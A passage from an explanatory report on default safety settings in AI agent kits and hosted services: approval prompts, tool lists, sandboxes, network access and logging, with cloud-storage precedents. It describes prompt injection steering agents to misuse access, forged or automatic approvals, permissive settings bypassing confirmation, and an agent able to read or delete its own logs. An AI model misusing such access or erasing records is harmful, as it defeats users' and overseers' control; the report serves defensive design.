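In nearly all of these kits, the request for approval goes to the developer's program, and the end user sees it only if the program shows it. OpenAI writes that "a person or policy" can decide. Google refers to a human or a supervising system, and Mistral AI refers to "a user or your system". Mistral AI's connectors request approval only for tools that the developer lists. Microsoft goes further by making the calling program responsible for getting the user's answer, but its framework cannot check that the program did so.

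Several official examples approve every request automatically. OpenAI's sample collects the pending requests, prints each tool's name and approves them all in a loop. One of Microsoft's sets the user's approval to true, with a note to replace this with real input. Vercel's sample approves the deletion of a file and records the reason as "User confirmed the file can be deleted", although the code never asks a user and leaves that step for the developer to add. If a developer shipped Vercel's sample unchanged, the agent would delete the file without asking anyone and record that the user had agreed.

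Automatic approval is sometimes sensible, since a program that checks a payment against an approved invoice may be more reliable than a tired clerk. But a product described as "requiring approval" for risky actions may not involve a person, and an auditor would have to see the code that answers the requests to find out.

Even when the program shows approval buttons to a user, the answer may not come from that user. In the usual setup for a chat page built with Vercel's kit, the user's browser sends the whole conversation, including any approvals, back to the server at each turn. The server checks that the tool's inputs have the right form and applies the developer's rules again, but someone who controls the browser can still forge an approval. Vercel offers a fix in which the server signs each approval request and later verifies the signature. The fix is off by default and has "experimental"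 in its name.

A request may also never reach the function the developer wrote to handle it. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, that function, `canUseTool`, is the last of six checks. If an earlier check approves a call, for instance because the tool's name is on a list of allowed tools, the function never runs. If the developer put the user's confirmation dialog in that function, the SDK would skip it without an error. The TypeScript version now issues a warning in two such cases, but it can't detect rules from separate settings files.

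### Codex and tools without labels

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies partly on annotations that the owner of an MCP server can attach to a tool, such as those marking it as read-only or destructive. OpenAI requires approval for any tool marked as destructive, even if it is also marked as read-only. Tools with no annotations are harder to handle.

On 16 April 2026 OpenAI added a setting that lets a Codex user choose one approval mode for all the tools on a custom MCP server. Previously this was possible only for apps that connect through OpenAI's own system. According to OpenAI's *Configuration*, Codex first checks for a setting on the individual tool, then for the new server-wide default, and uses the `auto` mode if it finds neither. Under `auto`, a tool without annotations runs without asking the user, according to Daniel Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026), an independent guide to the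 Codex command-line tool. The April change therefore made it easier to require approval for tools without annotations, but a user who sets nothing still gets no prompt for them.

Under the MCP specification, by contrast, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can make changes and that those changes may be destructive. A client that followed this strictly would prompt the user before every harmless search on a server without annotations, and Vaughan reports that many community servers still had none in July 2026. OpenAI's fallback avoids those prompts, but a server owner who forgot to label the search tool probably forgot to label the delete tool too.

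In July OpenAI added a mode called `writes`, which is off by default and lets only tools labelled read-only run without approval. Unlabelled tools need approval, and the user can't approve a tool once for the whole session. Vaughan recommends the mode for everyday work but warns against it in automated pipelines, where Codex would wait for approval with nobody there to give it. The mode relies on the server's owner to label tools accurately, so a tool that deletes records would run without a prompt if it were labelled only as read-only.

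Products from the same company can therefore treat an unlabelled MCP tool differently. OpenAI's Responses API requests approval before using it, unless the developer has copied the "never" setting from the quickstart, while Codex runs it without requesting approval. Anthropic's hosted service requests approval regardless of a tool's labels.

### When platform, author and user disagree

Docker has the most explicit rule for disagreements between the person who writes an agent and the person who runs it: "author defaults never outrank you". Both can choose a safety mode, from `strict`, which requires approval for every call, to `autonomous`, which requires it for almost none. When a new session starts, Docker looks first for a mode typed on the command line, then in the user's saved settings, then in the author's. If neither person has chosen a mode, read-only tools run without approval and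 all other tools require it.

The protection works only if the user has set a preference. If an agent's author declares `autonomous` and a user downloads it without having set a mode, the agent runs every tool without prompting the user. Docker warns about this and suggests that users save a mode of their own.

Docker's rule also covers modes but not permissions for individual tools. Docker combines the author's list of permitted tools with the user's, and a permission on either list overrides the mode. If an author's file permits the shell, shell commands run without a prompt even for a user who chose `strict`. The user can stop them by denying the shell, because a denial from either side always takes precedence, but the agent then has no shell. Docker enforces all of this in software on the user's side and advises against relying on it for agents the user doesn't trust.

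In Codex, the more specific setting takes priority, so a permissive setting on one tool overrides a cautious default for the whole server. In Vercel's kits, the rules set by the developer of the finished application take priority. For example, Chat SDK's ready-made tools for writing messages require approval by default, but a rule in the application overrides that. The application's rules don't apply, however, to tools that the model's supplier runs on its own servers.

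Denials are harder to override than requirements to ask for approval. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a rule that denies a tool applies even in `bypassPermissions` mode, and in Vercel's kit, a denial on the server stops a call even if the user's approval is properly signed. If an organisation requires one of its Claude connectors to ask for approval, Anthropic's SDK sends every call to that connector to the developer's function, even if the developer has permitted the call elsewhere, and gives the organisation's requirement as the reason. But the function can still return "allow" without showing anyone the request.

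## Which tools an agent can reach when nobody sets limits

A confirmation step protects only the tool calls that somebody reviews. For other calls, four controls determine what an agent can do: the enabled tools, the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) those tools can use, the sandbox that separates the agent's files and programs from other systems, and the network addresses the agent can contact.

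A tight setting on one control can make up for a loose one on another. An agent with a shell but no network connection can do little damage outside its own workspace. If the agent also has open network access and a token for a customer database, it can use the shell to delete customer records.

### The four controls in hosted services and open frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted agent services with two open frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. LangGraph is LangChain's library for building agents as a series of connected steps.

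| Control | Anthropic's hosted agents | OpenAI's hosted agents | LangGraph and CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every tool in the standard toolset is on | Workspace includes Python, Node.js and command-line tools | The tools that the developer supplies |
| Credentials | None until the developer adds them | None until the developer adds them | Whatever the developer's program can read |
| Sandbox | New Linux container for each session | Separate Linux workspace for each session | None around an ordinary tool function |
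| Network | Open if created through the API, closed through Claude Studio | Open, unless a saved template restricts it | Same access as the developer's program |

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* reports eight tools in Anthropic's toolset and calls the default configuration "maximally permissive", though it also describes the platform's security architecture as strong. A developer can disable individual tools, or start with every tool off and enable only the ones the agent needs.

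Credentials are the one control that is restrictive when left blank, because a platform doesn't have its customers' passwords. The risk starts when a developer supplies one. The familiar method is an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up, but OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read these values. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a vault that keeps the real secret outside the sandbox. According to *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a set of unofficial notes, Anthropic inserts a vault's secret only into requests to hosts that both the credential's and the environment's settings allow. However, developers have to choose the vault, and they are probably used to environment variables.

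Both hosted services provide a sandbox by default. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* states that each session gets its own container, even when several sessions share a configuration. In LangGraph and CrewAI, an ordinary tool is a function inside the developer's own program. Unless the developer isolates it, the function can use any file, secret or network connection available to that program.

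### Opposite network defaults from the same company

According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, an environment that a developer creates through the API defaults to `unrestricted` networking, while one created through Claude Studio defaults to `limited`. With `unrestricted` networking, an agent can reach the whole internet except for a safety blocklist. With `limited` networking and no further configuration, it can't reach any hosts. Claude Code's cloud sessions fall between the two because Anthropic starts them with a list of allowed domains.

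OpenAI's defaults also differ between services. Its hosted agents can contact any outside address by default, but the containers behind its hosted shell tool have no outbound access until an administrator approves a list of hosts for the organisation and the developer requests access in the code. A developer who moved a task from the shell tool to a hosted agent could therefore give it open network access without changing a network setting. An organisation can prevent this by setting a restrictive network policy in a template, because a session can't broaden the policy it inherits. However, MCP servers that run as local programs currently require open access when OpenAI hosts them, so a developer who needs one can't limit access to a list of hosts.

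In June 2026, Anthropic recommended limited networking for production, but most of the examples in the same guide set it to `unrestricted`. By November, the examples used `limited`, which closes the network with a few exceptions, and Anthropic had added a list of the risks of unrestricted access. One is that "model behavior is not a security control", since an agent may try a different route after a website blocks it. An API request that leaves the networking field blank still gets unrestricted access.

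Until the autumn, even when developers chose `limited`, the sandbox's list of allowed hosts did not apply to the agent's web search and page-fetching tools, which run on Anthropic's servers, outside the sandbox. On 7 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company extended the list to both tools. It also limited page fetching to addresses that had already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. Addresses that the model writes itself no longer qualify, which makes it harder for a manipulated agent to leak private data in a web address. This limit applies whatever network setting the developer chose.

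Network settings can also allow more than their names suggest. Anthropic's `allow_package_managers` option sounds like permission to download software, but its list of hosts includes GitHub and other sites that store code. *Claude Managed Agents Environments* says that access is per host, so an agent that can download from GitHub can also upload to it. Anthropic maintains the list and can add hosts later.

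### A list of allowed tools that doesn't remove the others

The `allowed_tools` setting in Anthropic's Agent SDK only approves the listed tools in advance, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. A developer who sets it to `["Read"]` might expect an agent that can only read files, but the model can still request the shell and the file-editing tools. The SDK applies other rules to those requests.

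The permission mode determines what happens when an agent requests an unlisted tool. In `default` mode, the request can go to the developer's approval function, so the mistake may show up as an unexpected prompt or a failed call. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the SDK approves the request. An agent with `allowed_tools` set to `["Read"]` can then run shell commands and overwrite files, although its configuration appears to permit only reading. Sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent starts) inherit the mode, and the developer cannot tighten it for individual sub-agents.

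Two other settings do block tools, as their names suggest. The SDK refuses any tool on the `disallowed_tools` list in every mode, and `dontAsk` mode refuses everything that nobody has approved in advance. Anthropic recommends combining `dontAsk` with `allowed_tools` for a locked-down agent. This protection requires both settings, and a developer who knows only one has no reason to look for the other. A code reviewer could also mistake a short list of allowed tools for a limit.

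### Four frameworks in their default configuration

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) asked what a framework's defaults would prevent if an attacker fully controlled the model's output. An attacker could gain some control through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or other content that the agent reads. If the attacker has full control, the model's good judgement can't prevent harm, so only limits outside the model can help.

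They considered four threats. An attacker might get the agent to misuse access it legitimately has, a problem known as the confused deputy. An attacker might also steal a token and use it from another machine. Injected text might lead the agent to use permissions its task doesn't require. A compromised sub-agent might have far more access than its part of the work needs.

| Threat | LangGraph 1.2.10 | CrewAI 1.15.13 | AutoGen 0.7.5 | MCP authorization rules, July 2026 |
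|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of legitimate access | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Reuse of a stolen token | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Partly prevented |
| Use of permissions beyond the task | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Compromised sub-agent with broad access | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
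| How the researchers checked | Ran it with a scripted agent | Inspected the code | Inspected the code | Read the specification |

MCP better limits the misuse of stolen tokens because its authorization rules require each token to name the server it is for, so a thief cannot use it on a different server. But the rules provide no way to narrow access each time one agent delegates to another.

The table has 16 results but far fewer independent findings. All 12 results for LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen come from the same gap, which is that none of them has a built-in system for deciding who may do what. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three is presented as having one. The LangGraph test used a script in place of a model, so it doesn't measure how often a real model would follow an attacker's instructions. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product to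 fill this gap, though they cite separate work that found a similar absence in LangGraph and two other toolkits.

They also built a small authorization program, about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and tools. It gives each sub-agent a short-lived token that only that sub-agent can use, and only for its own task. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad token. The size of this gap follows from the number of actions and the size of the tasks, both of which the researchers chose. The timing result is more informative, with each check taking about 2.6 millionths of a second.

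Frameworks probably omit such checks because someone has to specify which actions each task needs, not because of the computing required. A framework's maintainers can't do that for tools they have never seen, which is also one reason kits leave confirmation off. They could still ship a default that passes a sub-agent only the credentials the developer names, though this would require more setup.

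### What public repositories declare

Defaults matter less if developers routinely replace them. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined what developers had written in 3,171 public GitHub repositories for coding agents. They found 9,295 candidates through GitHub topics, mentions in project descriptions, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces, then removed any that had no agent configuration, contained only written instructions, or were sparse or duplicates. That left 2,660 assembled setups and 511 collections of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and sometimes scripts.

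| Declaration | Setups | Skill collections |
|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Skill that approves a broad set of tools in advance | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| At least one of these | 409 (15.4%) | 19 (3.7%) |

The most common problem is that developers name an MCP package without specifying a version. The software that installs the package then chooses a version by default, and the choice can change from one installation to the next. Of the 1,063 setups with any MCP configuration, 24.5% had such a package. The rest did not necessarily specify versions, because some MCP servers run remotely and need no package.

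Broad permissions are overrides because somebody wrote them into the file. One example in the study lets an agent run any Python program without asking. Such entries can make a protective default irrelevant, but only 165 of the setups studied (6.2%) had one in their settings or in a skill. This fits Madatha's finding that few agent files in public repositories declare permissions at all.

The selection favours projects that advertise or distribute agent tools, so the percentages don't describe agent projects in general. Private company repositories may also look different. Kapner and colleagues read files without running any agents. A file can grant a broad permission that the agent program never loads, or that a company's policy blocks. A broad permission can also be reasonable, for instance in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing. The study did not measure how many exposures the scanner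 missed.

What an agent can run depends on the agent program's own rules, and the scanner missed one of them. It treated broad permission to use `find`, a program that searches for files, as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. Claude Code does not automatically approve that use. A second program, written to check the scanner, made the same mistake, and the researchers removed 62 findings after reading Anthropic's documentation. Human review was also limited. One researcher judged the findings and agreed with the earlier labels 93.3% of the time, but only 70.7% on the contested cases that a language model had decided.

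### Required and optional clauses in MCP

MCP, which most of the agents in the AI Agent Index support, is the clearest case of one supplier's design reaching many products. Most developers use the standard through an official SDK for their programming language. When the specification leaves something open, the SDK's maintainers decide it for everyone who builds on the SDK.

The specification marks its clauses with standard keywords. MUST sets a requirement, SHOULD makes a recommendation that an implementer can set aside for good reason, and MAY grants a permission. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 clauses in the mid-2025 version:

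| Type of clause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MUST, in all cases | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST, under a stated condition | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and other non-mandatory wording | 138 | 50.2% |

The 78.5% of clauses described as optional include conditional requirements, which is a broad definition of optional. For example, a server that runs locally can ignore a clause that applies only to networked servers, but a networked server has to follow it. About half the clauses are optional in the ordinary sense.

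The wording is loose for compatibility, because some servers add and remove tools while they run and others never change. Requiring every server to announce changes to its tools would force the unchanging ones to include a feature they never use, so under the specification, servers that support the announcement SHOULD send it. Yang and colleagues compared the official SDKs and found that the TypeScript version sent the announcement but the Python version did not.

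They say the omission could let a malicious server quietly replace a tool's description with one containing instructions for the model. But a malicious server could withhold the notice even if its SDK supported it. The missing feature matters more for honest servers, whose users may not learn that a tool has changed since they approved it. Protection against a malicious server has to come from the client, for example through Anthropic's rule that MCP tools wait for approval.

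The researchers searched all ten official SDKs by using conventional code analysis to find the code relevant to each clause, then having a language model judge whether that code did what the clause describes. They found 1,270 omissions, with an estimated precision of 86%, so roughly one in seven is probably a false alarm. A further step was supposed to separate harmless omissions from dangerous ones, but it marked 1,265 of the 1,270 as exploitable, so it gives little help in judging which ones matter.

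The maintainers' responses are better evidence. Maintainers acknowledged 20 of the researchers' 26 reports and gave five a high priority. MCP's maintainers also invited the researchers to contribute their tool to a planned set of conformance tests. Such tests could reduce the differences between SDKs without making more clauses mandatory.

### How far a flaw in an SDK can spread

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) examines flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A search returned 119 records up to February 2026, many about unrelated things also abbreviated MCP. After filtering, 24 remained: 11 in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs. Of these, 21 had high or critical severity ratings in the catalogue.

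Although SDK flaws are the smallest group, He and colleagues argue that they have the "widest blast radius". An SDK flaw reaches beyond the users of a single server because it enters every project built on the SDK. One correction in the SDK can also replace many separate ones. The argument is sound, but it rests on two cases from the TypeScript SDK, and the study does not count affected projects. A flaw in a very popular server could reach more people than one in a rarely used SDK.

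Until version 1.24.0, the TypeScript SDK for MCP servers left protection against DNS rebinding off by default. Developers often run MCP servers on their own computers and assume that outsiders can't reach them. But a hostile web page can sometimes reach a local server through DNS rebinding, which manipulates the internet's address system so that the developer's browser treats the server as part of the page's own site. Server software can defend against this by checking which site name a request was meant for. Because the SDK didn't enable this protection, developers who had never heard of DNS rebinding built exposed servers by following its defaults.

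The dataset gives weaker support to the study's broader claim that these flaws reflect missing security requirements in the specification "rather than isolated developer error". The researchers attributed only three of the 24 flaws to gaps in the protocol. Eighteen involve poor input checking, an old kind of programming mistake, and a safer default would not have prevented most of them. Three of those 18 were in Anthropic's own server for Git, a widely used system for tracking changes to code.

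A corrected default also takes time to spread. Servers built on the older TypeScript SDK stayed unprotected until their developers updated it or added a defence themselves. Pinning packages to fixed versions, as Kapner and colleagues recommend, can prolong the delay, because a server keeps its old SDK until somebody changes the pin. An unpinned server may pick up the safer default automatically, but it could also pick up a malicious release that way.

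## What is recorded by default, where it goes and who can read it

When confirmation and tool gating fail, an investigation depends on what the software was recording at the time.

### One tool call in Anthropic's log

A useful record of a run contains the request, each tool call with its exact inputs, the permission decision, the person or program that made it, and the result. Anthropic's hosted service stores a run as a list of timestamped events that cover most of this. In Anthropic's example, the automatic check blocks a command to delete a folder of reports. The event records the tool (`bash`), the full command (`rm -rf /workspace/reports`) and the outcome ("deny"). Its `evaluation` object contains the policy that produced the outcome, `auto`, and a reason code, `high_risk`, which doesn't show what made the command risky.

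When a call waits for approval, the decision is recorded in a later event, and an investigator has to use the call's ID to match them.

| Part of the run | Where Anthropic records it | What an investigator may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `user.message` | Who wrote the text, if the developer's program relayed it |
| Tool call and inputs | `agent.tool_use` or `agent.mcp_tool_use` | What a script did, if the command only names the script |
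| Outcome and policy | `evaluated_permission` and `evaluation` | Whether the developer chose the policy or left the field blank |
| Approval or refusal | `user.tool_confirmation` | Which person answered, or whether a person answered at all |
| Result | `agent.tool_result` | What happened later in outside systems |

The fourth row shows the most serious gap. In Anthropic's examples, the confirmation event has no field that identifies the person who decided. Anthropic's *Session event stream* includes sample code that approves every pending call in a loop, and its approvals would look the same in the log as a person's. A developer who needs to know who approved a call has to store the name separately, along with the call's ID.

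Since Anthropic's permission policies don't cover custom tools, the log contains the call and the result for those tools but nothing about permission.

Other records differ in what they include about approvals. Claude Code's traces, if a customer turns them on, separately record how long a tool call waited for a permission decision. An approval that took one second is weak evidence that anybody read a long command. Cloudflare's *Tracing*, a guide to the web infrastructure company's agent tools, lists approval requests among what a trace covers. OpenAI's *Tracing*, which covers OpenAI's hosted agents, lists the inputs, the result and any error in a tool call's entry, but no approval decision.

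Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* also suggests telling the agent to summarise what it did and found. The summary may help with debugging, but the model writes it, so it can be wrong. An attacker who has manipulated the agent through prompt injection may have influenced the summary too.

### Current defaults

OpenAI's Agents SDK records traces by default and sends them to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK*, tracing uses the same API key as the model calls, so the developer doesn't have to set anything up. A code change on GitHub (2025) shows that traces include the inputs and outputs of the model and tools unless the developer sets `trace_include_sensitive_data` to false. The trace then still lists each step, but without that content.

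By contrast, Anthropic's Agent SDK keeps telemetry export off until the developer enables it and chooses where to send the data, normally a server called a collector. The export uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software.

| Record | On by default | Message content | Who holds it | How long | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK traces | Yes | Yes | OpenAI | Not stated | `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1` |
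| OpenAI hosted agents' traces | Yes, for new sessions | Yes | OpenAI | Agent data stays until deleted | Not stated |
| Responses stored by OpenAI's API | Yes | Yes | OpenAI | At least 30 days | Set `store` to false |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | Yes | May include it | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Needs OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's hosted-agent transcripts | Yes | Yes | Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them | Host the agents oneself |
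| Claude Code usage metrics | Yes through Anthropic's API; normally no through other clouds | No code or file paths | Anthropic | Not stated | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Claude Code session transcripts | Yes | Yes | The user's computer | 30 days | `cleanupPeriodDays` changes the period |
| Claude Code and Agent SDK traces | No | Only if switched on | The customer's collector | The customer decides | Already off |

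The rows on Claude Code's metrics and local transcripts come from Anthropic's *Data usage* as it stood in May 2026. The API rows come from OpenAI's data guide as it stood in November.

Developers usually have to set up outside tracing services themselves. LangSmith, LangChain's service for inspecting agents, can record runs on Anthropic's hosted service, but only if the developer adds a wrapper to the code. LangChain supports this only in TypeScript and doesn't yet trace sub-agents fully, so the record could omit the part of a run in which a sub-agent caused harm.

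The table lists four separate OpenAI records, and turning one off leaves the others on. In a forum post titled *Sensitive data in logs*, a developer described successfully turning off tracing in the Agents SDK and finding two settings that stop the SDK from logging model and tool data. The sensitive data still appeared in the logs on OpenAI's dashboard.

The likely explanation is that the two extra settings control debugging messages on the developer's own machine, while the dashboard was showing responses that OpenAI's API stores by default. The developer would have had to set `store` to false in requests to the model to prevent this. This explanation is an inference from one user's account, but the settings do work separately. Even with all of them off, OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain the prompts and responses.

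Customers can ask OpenAI for zero data retention, under which OpenAI leaves their content out of those logs and treats `store` as false even if the code sets it to true. Alias Robotics, whose documentation for its own agent framework closely follows OpenAI's, notes that tracing is then unavailable. Customers who want the strongest privacy setting therefore have to build their own tracing.

Anthropic's documents are hard to reconcile on how long it keeps data from ordinary API calls. *Data usage* gives 30 days as the standard retention period for commercial customers, including API users. *API and data retention*, from December 2026, states that Anthropic doesn't retain prompts and outputs by default, but it also describes a settings menu in which "standard" means 30 days. The 30-day figure in *Data usage* may apply only to Claude Code, or the policy may have changed.

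Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards, which it calls Covered Models. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the cloud provider holds that data. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for a customer with zero retention.

Hosted agents leave the most data with the platform. Besides the transcript, Anthropic saves a checkpoint of the agent's sandbox, including every file the agent created, whenever a session goes idle. The checkpoint lets an investigator examine the files as well as the commands, but it also preserves any customer data the agent copied into its workspace. OpenAI's hosted agents are not eligible for zero retention, and Anthropic's are eligible only if the customer hosts them itself.

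Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days, but Anthropic also stores transcripts of these sessions for six years by default and makes them available through its Compliance API, an interface for retrieving an organisation's records. An employee who sees the local file disappear after a month could wrongly conclude that no copy remains.

### Copied switches and common formats

Other products have adopted OpenAI's names for logging settings, but as with `require_approval`, the same name can have a different effect. OpenAI's Python SDK leaves content out of traces if the variable `OPENAI_AGENTS_TRACE_INCLUDE_SENSITIVE_DATA` is set to "false", "no", "off" or "0". A small kit published by January Labs uses the same variable, but by default it leaves content out only if the value is exactly "0". A developer who brings over a configuration with the value "false" would therefore start recording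 prompts and tool results again, although the configuration appears to forbid it.

An unofficial Go version of the SDK also has tracing on by default, but it sends no traces to OpenAI until the developer configures an exporter, according to its guide, *Tracing*. Tracing can therefore be on by default without the platform receiving any data.

Tools that use the same trace format can differ in whether they include content by default. Claude Code's OpenTelemetry traces omit prompt text, tool inputs and tool outputs unless the customer switches each of them on. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, a third-party Python package that records OpenAI agents in the same format, includes prompts and the model's answers by default. Its documentation warns that they may contain highly sensitive user data. Sentry, whose software reports errors in other companies' applications, used to classify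 model and tool content as personal data, and before version 3.0 of its SDK it left this content out unless the developer asked for it.

Configuration files in a repository can also affect logging. Anthropic prevents a repository's settings from turning on Claude Code's telemetry export or choosing its destination, which stops a malicious project from sending a developer's data to a stranger. But a repository can still turn off parts of the export unless the organisation or the developer has fixed those settings elsewhere. If a company relies on the export to investigate accidents, a copied configuration file could leave it without records, so it should lock the settings centrally.

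### Who can read the records

On Anthropic's hosted service, only people with the Developer or Admin role can open the session viewer, which shows the model's thinking and the inputs and results of its tool calls. They can also download the events as a file. OpenAI lets a program export traces from its hosted agents if the organisation has enabled this and the program's key has permission to read traces. A broader permission to read agents also allows the export, so a key that a company issued for another purpose may give access to full conversations.

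The platform's own access depends on its policies and the customer's contract. OpenAI offers one form of retention in which no person reviews content unless the law requires it, and another in which its staff can review content that its classifiers flag. For its 30-day retention, Anthropic lets eligible organisations use their own encryption keys and gives them a log of access to their data.

End users see a record only if the product shows them one. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents show their reasoning and detailed traces of their actions, while 6 show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Another 12 provide no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. An agent without a visible trace may still send a full one to its developer or to the platform.

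The Index is least informative about enterprise agents. For many of them, it could not determine from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. Six of the enterprise platforms let agents start on an event, such as a new email, and finish without human involvement. When no user is watching, a record may be the only way to discover a mistake.

### Why a safe logging default is harder to define

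Most people would agree that the cautious default for confirmation is to ask first, even if the prompts are annoying. It is less obvious which default is cautious for logging, because recording protects some people and exposes others.

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to answer its email, and the agent sends one patient's test results to another patient. With a full trace, the clinic can find out which message went to whom, whether other patients were affected, and whether an instruction hidden in an email caused the mistake. Without one, it may not even be able to warn the right people. But to have that trace on the day of the mistake, the clinic must have been recording every patient's messages all along, and its supplier may hold them. The patients probably had no say in either choice. (Some companies also have legal duties to keep logs.)

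Traces also reveal information about the developer's business. OpenAI's traces of hosted agents can include the agent's instructions, the tools it calls, and customers' requests. A lab that sells its own agents could learn from these traces which products customers want and how competitors build them. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train models on this data without permission, but a firm concerned about competition also has to check whether its contract allows other uses.

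Developers may also be unusually likely to leave logging defaults unchanged, because their first test runs the same way with tracing on or off. They may not discover that data is being recorded until a customer asks where it went, or that nothing was recorded until after an accident. If so, the platform's choice of default probably matters more for logging than for confirmation, though no study has measured this.

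### Three designs for the record

A platform can hold full records itself, leave full records with the developer, or record actions without their content.

| Design | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record at the platform | Anthropic's hosted-agent transcripts | Exists even if the developer never thought about logging | Platform accumulates personal and business data |
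| Full record at the developer | Claude Code's local transcripts | Developer controls access and deletion | Developer has to protect the record and keep it long enough |
| Actions without content | Anthropic's Cowork export | Exposes much less if it leaks | Often can't show what an action did |

Records kept by the platform are the most likely to exist when somebody needs them. The agent cannot reach them, unlike a file on the machine where it works. But they are not fully independent evidence, because Anthropic's customers can delete a session, including one that would show their own negligence.

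The developer's records need more care. Claude Code stores its transcripts as unencrypted text in the user's home folder, where an agent with broad access to the computer could probably read or delete them. Sending a copy to a collector on another machine avoids this, but the developer has to set that up and turn on the recording of content. Even then, Claude Code adds a tool's output to the trace only if the call succeeds, so a command that deleted half a folder before failing would leave no output in the trace.

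Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can export a record of its activity to an organisation's collector. According to Anthropic, current versions leave prompts, responses and tool inputs out of this record by default. An administrator can still see that the agent used a tool and when, which is enough to notice activity at unusual hours. But without the inputs, the record can show only that a shell command ran, whether it installed a package or deleted a folder.

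One compromise, which Sentry lets developers choose, is to record each tool's inputs but not its outputs. For a shell, this keeps the command and drops the contents of any files it printed. It works less well for an email tool, because its input is the message itself, so the best default probably varies by tool. A platform could set a default for its own shell, but it knows as little about the data in a developer's functions as it does about their risks.

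Both labs now also offer arrangements in which the customer provides the storage and automated safety checks still run. OpenAI calls its version Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic's is part of its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In Anthropic's version, sealed safety data goes to the customer's storage instead of Anthropic's. This could let a platform detect some misuse without a readable archive of its customers' work. However, Anthropic's hosted agent service doesn't run sessions under this arrangement, and OpenAI lists its hosted agents as ineligible for zero retention.

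## What happened when cloud and database suppliers changed their defaults

Nobody has yet measured what happens to agent products when a platform tightens a default, but some cloud and database suppliers have tightened theirs. Amazon, MongoDB and Microsoft each had a product that customers often left exposed. All three at first relied on customers to protect themselves, and later shipped a stricter default.

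Cloud companies usually cite the shared responsibility model to justify relying on customers for some of the security work. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its version in *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware and software that run its services. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, and how much that involves depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual server has to patch its operating system and configure its firewall. With a storage service such as S3, AWS looks after the operating system, but the customer still manages the data and decides who can read it.

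The model makes customers responsible for configuration but doesn't specify the default settings, which only the supplier can choose.

### Amazon S3

S3 customers keep their files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, but an owner could open one to the internet by changing its access control list (a list of who may use it) or by writing a bucket policy (a rule about access). Until late 2018, S3 had no separate safeguard against doing this by accident.

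Owners opened many S3 buckets to the public. Prince (2013), in *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Data to Public Due to Bad ‘Bucket’ Settings*, reported that the security company Rapid7 had examined 12,328 buckets and found 1,951 public, about one in six. Some of these were presumably meant to be public, since companies also use S3 to host websites. But a series of leaks in 2017 involved data that nobody would publish on purpose. iTnews' *AWS warns users about open S3 buckets* lists 6 million Verizon customer records and top-secret files held by Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor. AWSInsider's *Yet Another Misconfigured Amazon S3 Bucket Exposes Dow Jones Customer Data* (2017) adds personal information about nearly 200 million American voters.

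AWS responded by warning customers. In July 2017 it emailed those with open buckets, acknowledging that there are good reasons to make a bucket public but asking them to reconsider. That November it added an orange label to public buckets in its dashboard, as Fortune (2018) reported. These measures fit the shared responsibility model, since the customer had made the mistake and AWS was helping to find it. Rapid7's researcher had taken the same view of the 2013 findings, blaming the buckets' owners rather than Amazon and pointing out that buckets were private by default (Help Net Security, *Thousands of Amazon S3 buckets left open exposing private data*).

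In November 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides a bucket's other rules. When it is fully on, S3 rejects new rules that would make the bucket public and ignores existing ones. AWS turned it on for new buckets created in the web console. For more than four years, buckets created through the API, an SDK or a template, the usual routes for software developers, still started without it. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), dated 13 December, announced that the block would cover new buckets "regardless of how they are created". The change began on 5 April 2023 and reached every region by the end of that month (AWS, 2023). Existing buckets kept their settings.

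AWS had therefore added a second barrier to public access, which was already off by default. AWS's *Heads-Up*, a notice to developers, explains how to override the block. The developer first deletes it, which requires a separate permission, and then grants public access. Trying to grant access without deleting the block first results in an error.

The best measurements come from Datadog, a company that sells cloud monitoring and looks at the settings in its customers' accounts.

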